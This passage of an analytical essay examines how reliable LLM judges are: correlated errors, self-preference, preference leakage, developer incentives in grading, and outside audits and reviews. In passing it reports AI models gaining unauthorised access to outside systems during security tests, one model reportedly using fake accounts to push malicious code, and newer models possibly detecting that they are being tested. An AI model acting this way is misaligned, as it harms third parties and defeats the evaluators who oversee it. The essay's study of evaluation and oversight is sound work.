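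*SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling data for online shopping, reports an almost identical correlation of 0.36, which made 21 judge configurations equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. In this study the panel did beat every individual judge, so a panel can be worth running even though its size is a poor guide to its reliability.

### Which models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. They measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. This matters for judging because a judge that reached a different wrong answer would still reject the generator's. Among the 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, they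 agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random.

A common origin explains part of why models share errors. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 points to a pair's agreement on errors, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On the smaller one, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the effect of accuracy, since two strong models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly appear to share an error. If the rest is real, replacing an old judge with a better one from another company may not make the judge's remaining errors much more independent of those of the models it grades.

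Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Their similarity measure, CAPA, starts from the probabilities that two models give to the options of a multiple-choice question:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, if each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.8, and there are four options, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.80, CAPA is 0.42. Without the correction for chance, any two accurate models would look similar because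 both are usually right.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and this held after controlling for each model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%).

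Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes alone can produce the same pattern, as generators A and B show, even though the name suggests favouritism. We can't tell from the scores which explanation applies.

### More accurate or more independent

A judge's activations might indicate that a statement is false even when the judge accepts it in writing. Gorbett and colleagues therefore compared written verdicts with linear probes in 15 open models from five families. They had pairs of models check the same statements and measured false agreement, the share of false statements that both models accepted. Because the models answered "yes" too often, the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that written verdicts and probes accepted the same number of statements. The formula for two judges then splits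 false agreement into two parts.

| | Written verdicts | Probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Almost all the improvement is in the first row. The probes made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts. The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled statements, while the models answered without training for the task.

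Pairing models from different families had little effect on false agreement, for the same reason. It lowered the error correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For the two judges with error rates of 10% and 15%, for example, lowering their correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 reduces the share of bad answers that both pass from 4.2% to 3.1%. Halving the better judge's error rate instead reduces it to 2.7%.

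False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models and datasets, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than checking whether the models are related. Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, there is no contradiction to reveal the error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, and contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false.

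These models checked fixed statements. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text the other wrote.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

On matters of taste, judge models can agree with one another about something that people don't care about. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five judge models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two individual scorers.

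| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Random errors in the judges' scores can't explain the first two rows, because such errors would also have lowered the judges' agreement with one another. The judges must have been responding consistently to something that mattered less to the raters. Judges agreed much more closely with people on task quality, which depends on constraints that a reader can check. Averaging more judges doesn't solve the problem, because the average moves towards whatever the judges have in common.

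Some developers nevertheless use consensus as the reference label. Zhang and colleagues, who trained CompassJudger-2, also built JudgerBenchV2, a benchmark for judges. It treats the majority verdict of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B as correct, so a judge loses marks when it is right and the majority is wrong. The team used a majority to avoid relying on the biases of a single person or model, but the two DeepSeek models can outvote Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-V3 also got the highest score of all the judges tested. Being one of the three may have helped it, although Qwen3-235B was also one of them and scored lower than the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B.

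### Preference leakage

Developers can also create an overlap by training a generator on answers written by a model related to the judge. The judge then favours the generator, called the student, because the student has picked up habits that the judge rewards. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. In this case, the judge and student share preferences rather than factual errors.

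To test whether a judge favors models trained on its own answers, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's answers. Each of the three original models then judged the trained models against one another on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

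The preference leakage score uses two teachers, each with its own student, and both teachers judge both students. For each student, it takes the win rate under the student's own teacher, subtracts the student's average win rate under both teachers, and divides the difference by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

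| Teachers, also serving as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in the two pairs that include Gemini and absent in the third. GPT-4o and Llama may judge style so similarly that neither favors its own student over the other's. The score compares the judges only with each other, so it can't show which is closer to human preferences. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged comparisons that people had labelled, with some answers from related students such as Vicuna. Its rate of wrongly choosing its student's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly choosing the other answer.

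Leakage weakened as the judge's relationship to the student became more distant. Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini test on the Mistral students with other judges. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are close relatives of the teachers, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Adding an intermediate model made much less difference, as the score was still 19% to 22% when a student of the judge wrote the training answers for a new student.

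The training method also affected leakage. Students trained on the teachers' preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), instead of copying their answers, had a score of 5.2%. Mixing in text from people or other models reduced leakage roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold.

The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge to identify the author won't reveal the problem. A small classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time, which shows that each teacher had left recognisable traces in its student's answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, measured with a newer Gemini judge. Paraphrasing didn't help on the human-labelled comparisons, but correcting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples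 cut the gap from 17.8 points to 7.3.

### The ancestry of five dedicated judges

A dedicated judge may be linked to a generator through a shared base model, or through other models that supplied the labels or wrote the evaluations the judge learned from. The table traces these links for FARE (Xu and colleagues), SFR-Judge (Wang and colleagues), CompassJudger-2 (Zhang and colleagues) and JudgePanel (Qian and colleagues). The last column is inferred from the others, not measured.

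| Judge | Base model | Source of training labels and evaluations | Generators it can't grade independently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FARE-20B | gpt-oss-20B | Labels from people, answer keys and leading models; its own evaluations | OpenAI's models and those that supplied labels |
| SFR-Judge-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | Labels from people and models; evaluations by Llama-3.1-70B | Llama |
| SFR-Judge-12B | Mistral NeMo 12B | The same as SFR-Judge-70B | Mistral and Llama |
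| CompassJudger-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Labels from people and answer keys; evaluations and some style labels by Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen |
| JudgePanel | Qwen3-14B | Labels from human voters; discussions by a panel of unnamed models | Qwen and the panel's models |

SFR-Judge-12B was trained on evaluations that a Llama model wrote, so a developer who chose it for its Mistral base would not get a judge unrelated to Llama. An outsider can't fully check JudgePanel for such links, because Qian and colleagues don't name the panel's models.

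Human labels don't necessarily correct a factual error that a judge inherits from its base model. FARE's training drops any item that the judge gets wrong in all four attempts. If the base model has learned that glass flows, training may drop the answer about medieval windows and leave the error in place. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, also provides no training signal when every attempt at an item is wrong. The filter is therefore most likely to remove the items on which the judge most needs correction. Training on the bare label, without first requiring a correct evaluation, would keep those items.

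### Which kinds of separation help

Giving the judge separate weights from the generator is the best-supported way to reduce shared errors, but the benefit is modest. In all three studies that made the comparison, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. The difference in correlation was 0.10 for Gorbett and colleagues' main probes and 0.19 in *SynthAVE*, where some of the same-family judges may have been one model with different prompts. It was only 0.05 in Kohli's panel, where the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell from 2.2 independent votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

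There is less evidence for choosing a judge from a different developer. Kim and colleagues separated the developer's effect from the base architecture's on only one leaderboard, where the developer's effect was 6.6 points. Their results concern models answering questions, so the effect on judging is uncertain.

It is clear that separating the training data reduces preference leakage when a generator would otherwise be trained on answers from the judge or a closely related model. The experiments by Li and colleagues don't show whether separation also reduces shared factual errors, and they didn't include a dedicated judge that had learned from the same teacher as the generator. A separate paper, *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), addresses the bias that a judge acquires from its teacher.

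*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, separates two ways a judge can be linked to a generator. Some of its judges are related to the coach's base model, larger hosted judges are used to test the link to the coach's training data, and a Gemma judge has neither link. The difference in size is a drawback, because a larger judge may score differently for reasons unrelated to ancestry.

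None of these studies measures whether training a judge on human labels or answer keys, instead of a teacher's verdicts, makes its errors more independent of the generators'. Kohli lists specialist fine-tuning among the possible remedies that remain open. Developers could test the effect of the training labels by training two copies of one base model, one on answer keys and the other on a teacher's verdicts, and comparing which wrong answers each copy accepts. They can already test the effect of the base model with the 8B and 12B SFR-Judge models, which share a teacher and training data but have different base models.

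A developer choosing a judge can measure the effect of shared errors without knowing their cause, because the judge's specificity on a generator's own answers already reflects every mistake the two share. If a related judge catches 90% of that generator's bad answers and an unrelated one catches 80%, the related judge is better at detecting bad answers, despite its relation to the generator.

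## The incentives of developers, evaluation companies and public bodies

A developer who can measure a judge's specificity still decides which judges to measure, which one to use and whether to publish the result. Those decisions depend on people's interests. If a Qwen judge overrates Qwen answers, the cause is its training, but Alibaba, the company that builds Qwen, gains if customers believe the scores. A judge is institutionally independent when the organisations that build, own and select it have no stake in the scores of the models it grades.

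Having no stake in the result is separate from statistical independence. A university with no stake in any developer might use a Llama judge to compare Llama with Gemma, and the judge's preference for its own model family could still distort the result. Meta, which builds Llama, might try five judges unrelated to Llama and keep the one that scored Llama highest. That choice would favour Llama even without any family preference.

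The argument for outside judges runs as follows:

1. Developers gain from high published scores.
2. They choose the judge, its version, the rubric and which results to publish.
3. Those choices change the results.
4. So developers' grading of their own models deserves less trust than grading by someone with no stake.

### What developers gain and what they control

The first premise should be that developers gain from scores that make their models look good, which are not always high scores. High scores do help in the benchmark tables of release reports, which are partly advertising. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compares its model with six rivals and prints the best score in each row in bold. On tests of dangerous abilities or misbehaviour, a developer gains from a low score, because a high one may oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release.

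A company may publish information that makes it look bad even when it has a motive not to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed the eleven-month gap in its safeguards that the title refers to.

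Developers' own reports support the second premise. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes coding tests that DeepSeek ran in its own framework, and a competitive-programming rating that it calculated from 114 contest problems it had collected. DeepSeek left some entries blank for two rivals, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and didn't test GPT-5.4 on very long inputs. Its explanation, that the rivals' services were too busy or failed to answer many of its queries, is plausible, but readers can't check it.

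Developers have less control when someone else runs the test. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2 came fifth on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 votes from visitors the company didn't choose. Most of the benchmarks in both reports have answer keys or test programs, so judge models have little influence on the results in them.

Judge models matter more for claims about safety, where few answer keys exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which the company's own model, Claude, reviews its risk assessment. Developers know the danger of using their own models this way. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google warns that a judge may overrate models from its own family and recommends running at least two different models as judges. In Lagonsin's account, Google doesn't say that the judges should come from different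 companies.

### How far a change of grader moves a score

Two judges can agree closely and still produce very different scores. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) compares Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, which used the same rubric to judge whether AI agents had acted with integrity. They gave the same verdict in 216 of 240 cases, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, which many researchers would accept as good validation. Kimi-K3 was more lenient in all 24 of the other cases, so the pass rate was 40% with Kimi-K3 and 30% with Qwen3.8-Max.

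Rankings change less than scores when the judge changes. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, GPT-5.6 is the regular judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 gave the same ten models higher scores, by a roughly constant amount, and their rankings correlated with GPT-5.6's at 0.92 and 0.94. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), changing the judge to Claude Haiku 4.5 moved two of one model's scores by about 3 points each but didn't change the order of the three models tested.

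A developer that grades its own model and all its rivals' models with the same judge gains little from picking a lenient one. It gains much more if it uses the lenient judge only on its own model and copies its rivals' scores from reports that used a strict judge. Leniency also helps when the developer makes a claim about a single model, such as a 95% pass rate on a safety test.

The format of the judging may matter more than the choice of judge. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses judges' verdicts to predict how well new models will perform. Replacing the judge with another strong model changed the squared prediction error by a median of 0.30, while switching between pairwise judging and scoring answers singly changed it by 0.78. A developer that hires an outside judge but writes the instructions itself would therefore keep control of the more influential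 choice. The make-up of a panel can also matter, so *K-Bench*, a test of scientific agents, draws its three judges from three companies.

Even when the judge and its instructions are fixed, a developer can choose which run to report. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, used Kimi K3 to grade the same replies to 100 test items four times, with the randomness setting at zero. The judge found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of the replies usable, and the paper reports all four results and their mean of 51. A less scrupulous developer could have published only the 57, which would still have been a genuine result from another company's judge.

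Moonshot's report contains a larger swing that involves no judge model. Terminal-Bench tests whether an AI agent can complete tasks on a computer's command line. When Moonshot ran the agents in its own framework, Kimi K2 scored 30.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 8.3%. In a different framework, Terminus, GPT-4.1 led with 30.3% to Kimi K2's 25.0%. Moonshot published both results, but a company that had run only its own framework could have reported a lead of about 22 points without saying anything false.

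None of these cases shows that a developer picked a judge because it gives generous scores. The evidence for the third premise is about how much a developer could gain by doing so, not how often developers have tried.

### How much less trust

The argument doesn't determine how large the discount should be. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be better or worse than a rival, and each judge picks the better model 80% of the time. If the developer names a judge in advance and that judge picks the new model, the probability that the new model is better rises from 50% to 80%.

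Now suppose the developer tries three judges whose errors are independent, and publishes only favourable results. At least one judge will rate the new model higher 99% of the time if it is better and 49% of the time if it is worse. A published win then raises the probability that the new model is better to only 67%. If the developer had published all three verdicts and each had rated the new model higher, the probability would be 98%. Real judges share many of their errors, so selective publication would weaken the evidence less, and agreement among the three judges would strengthen it less.

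A score from a self-interested developer is thus weaker evidence, but still evidence. In the example, it is weaker because someone with a stake chose what to publish after seeing the results. Using another company's model as the judge doesn't solve this if the developer still chooses what to publish. It would help to let someone without a stake choose, or to make the choice before the results are known.

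The Agaram team took the second approach in its pairwise test. Before any replies existed, it wrote the judge's prompt and computed a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. Outsiders can rely on the hash only if the developer publishes it at the time. The developer also has to commit in advance to the number of runs and the rule for reporting them, or it can still pick the best run.

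### Developers' replies

Developers can argue that nobody needs accurate grades more than they do, because a team that believes inflated scores will build a worse model. This is a good reason to trust the grades engineers use internally, but a weaker reason to trust published grades, since a company can give its engineers one set and its customers another.

Developers can also say that they know their models best and hold most of the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) supports this in part. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed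 and that contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged.

No outside body could easily have run a search of that size. But Claude was judging the behaviour of Claude models, so it might have missed misbehaviour that it doesn't recognise as wrong. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious, which is encouraging but compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%. The gap in the first search was also discovered while staff were preparing material for an outsider. Anthropic's knowledge of its models makes it the best source of evidence about them, but others may be better placed to judge that evidence.

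A third reply is that developers can publish their graders and let others rerun them. An open dedicated judge suits this because anyone can download the same weights. If outsiders also had the prompt, the settings and the answers the judge graded, they could detect a miscalculated score, substitute a different judge or compare the verdicts with human labels. Outsiders still couldn't see the runs the developer left out, and a public grader gives every developer a fixed target to train against.

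### Grading for training and grading for release

The need for accurate grades is greatest in training, where a bad judge harms the company itself. Training is also where developers have gone furthest in removing the separation between judge and generator. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described using the model's own verdicts, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. To justify this, DeepSeek cited the model's score on RewardBench, 87.0% for single verdicts and 89.6% with voting, compared with 86.7% for the best version of GPT-4o.

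DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models when it trained DeepSeek-V4. On tasks without an answer key, the model grades its own attempts against rubrics during training, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek argues that this lets the model use its full reasoning ability when grading and requires few human labels.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in a similar way. The model wrote several answers to a request, then compared them in pairs using rubrics, some of which Moonshot staff wrote for particular kinds of request. To stop the model's judgement from drifting, Moonshot kept training it on problems whose answers a program can check, and relied on that skill carrying over to matters of taste.

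These judges are not statistically independent of the generator. If the model has wrongly learned that glass flows, it will reward its own answer about medieval windows. Problems with checkable answers can correct some of these errors, but it's unclear how much they help with tone or tact. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, neither report states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and neither does the report on the later Kimi K3. Their company builds a calibrated judge, so they have an interest in pointing this out.

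Self-grading in training doesn't by itself deceive anyone, because the developer isn't asking the public to believe the rewards. It becomes a problem when the developer uses the same standard in its release claims. Moonshot trained a separate judge to find factual claims that the source text doesn't support, and used it to reward Kimi K2 for faithfulness. It modelled this judge on the evaluation framework of FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark, and later reported the top score on it. The table shows this score and two others on similar tasks. Higher scores are better.

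| Benchmark | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Grounding | 88.5 | 86.6 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| HHEM v2.1 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| FaithJudge | 92.6 | 93.2 | 91.0 | 83.0 |

Kimi K2 also came first on HHEM and a close second on FaithJudge, both of which use graders from outside the company. Readers can tell from these two results that its good result on FACTS Grounding isn't just a product of training on something close to the test.

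### Companies that sell judges

A company that sells a judge has no model of its own to promote, but it has customers to keep. If those customers are developers who publish their scores, a company with a strict judge may lose them to a competitor with a more lenient one. If they are hospitals or banks choosing a chatbot, a judge that misses mistakes will cost them money, so strictness becomes a selling point. The same company may sell the same judge to both groups. An outside company's incentives therefore depend on who pays for a particular score and what that customer wants it to be.

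Vendors also compete on benchmarks for judges. They gain from high scores, choose the tests and the rival judges, and decide what to publish. CompassJudger-2 includes results on a benchmark that the same team built.

Agnihotri and Kapoor had the same conflict when they tested FuturixAI's judge, but they guarded against it by committing to six hypotheses before the main experiments. They reported full support for three and partial support for the other three, including the claim that their judge gives better probabilities than a scalar reward model. An outsider could still have chosen different benchmarks or a stronger competitor.

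An evaluator with no stake in the results isn't necessarily competent. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by one outside evaluation partner. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

### Public bodies

A public body doesn't need to sell scores or win customers. It may have other interests, such as helping the government attract AI companies or justifying its own budget, but these rarely depend on whether one model beats another. Its main difficulties are getting access to models and hiring skilled staff. It can test an unreleased model, or one with the safeguards removed, only if the developer agrees or the law requires the developer to allow it. It also competes with developers for the same people.

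The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 shows both the value and the limits of public testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute gave the model, with its usual security safeguards turned off, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. The institute itself published a report of the incident in August 2026, although the report exposed a weakness in its set-up as well as in the model.

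In October, the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The explanations were improved training, which would be good news for a developer, and the newer models' ability to detect that they were in a test, which would mean that the test no longer measures ordinary behaviour. With only the developer's analysis, readers would not have seen that the evidence supports more than one reading.

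### The comparison with financial auditing

People who favour outside evaluation often compare it to financial auditing, in which companies pay the firms that audit them. Payment alone therefore can't disqualify an evaluator, but auditing has other safeguards that make this arrangement tolerable. Auditors work to detailed common standards, can lose their licences and face lawsuits from investors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and made independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring them. Few such safeguards apply to evaluators of AI models. The guidance on model graders from NIST and the international network is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy for judges.

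The comparison with financial auditing also fails for a more basic reason. Accounting rules define revenue, and an auditor can check the company's figure against bank statements and customers' records, but helpfulness has no such rules or records. A developer that chooses the judge and rubric partly decides what counts as helpful, so it is closer to a company that writes its own accounting rules than to one that pays its auditor. Even if an audit confirmed that the developer ran its chosen judge correctly, the developer would still have partly set the standard its models were graded against.

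AI evaluation has one advantage over financial auditing in that an evaluation, unlike a company's financial year, can be repeated. An outsider can run a second judge on exactly the same answers for a few dollars, as researchers did when they switched from Qwen3.8-Max to Kimi-K3.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The review agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker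 than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can criticise a developer that controls publication. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the public may never learn of a review that a developer vetoes. METR also depends on developers' goodwill for future access, which could discourage criticism even when developers don't pay it. That pressure didn't stop METR (2026) from finding earlier, in May, that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

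Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR got much more access for two reviews it published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could now disclose the redactions and whether the missing material affected its findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

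The second review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Wider access gave the reviewers a better basis for their conclusions but left readers less able to check them. The right to disclose redactions helps because readers at least know how much they must take on trust.

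These reviews cover the choice of judge only indirectly. Anthropic's report describes automated monitoring of how its staff use its models, a task much like a judge's, and the October review criticised that monitoring. But reviewers who work from a written report can't run a different monitor on the same transcripts to see whether the result changes. They also didn't set out to check Anthropic's published scores on ordinary benchmarks. Either check would require the transcripts, the grader and its prompt.

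### The Illinois audits

All of METR's reviews required Anthropic's consent. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers, defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power, to have an outside audit every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as the first such mandate from a US state. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a self-described commitment, not an audit mandate.

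The developer hires and pays the auditor, as in finance. The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the resulting conflict by barring either party from having a financial interest in the other and barring fees that depend on the audit's findings. The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models and gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. But the developer still picks the auditor each year, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

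The public and the state see less than the auditor does. The developer publishes the audit report with redactions. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

The audit covers whether the developer complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. The law requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it sets danger thresholds and tests its models against them. The audit provisions don't mention judges, graders or rubrics, and benchmark scores for helpfulness or writing fall outside the law's focus on catastrophic risk.

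An auditor could review a developer's choice of judge if the developer's framework made a commitment about it. The framework could specify the judge for each dangerous-capability test, the human labels used to validate it and the conditions for replacing it, and the auditor could then check all three. If the framework promised only to run the tests, the auditor could confirm that they were run without checking whether the judge could recognise a dangerous answer.
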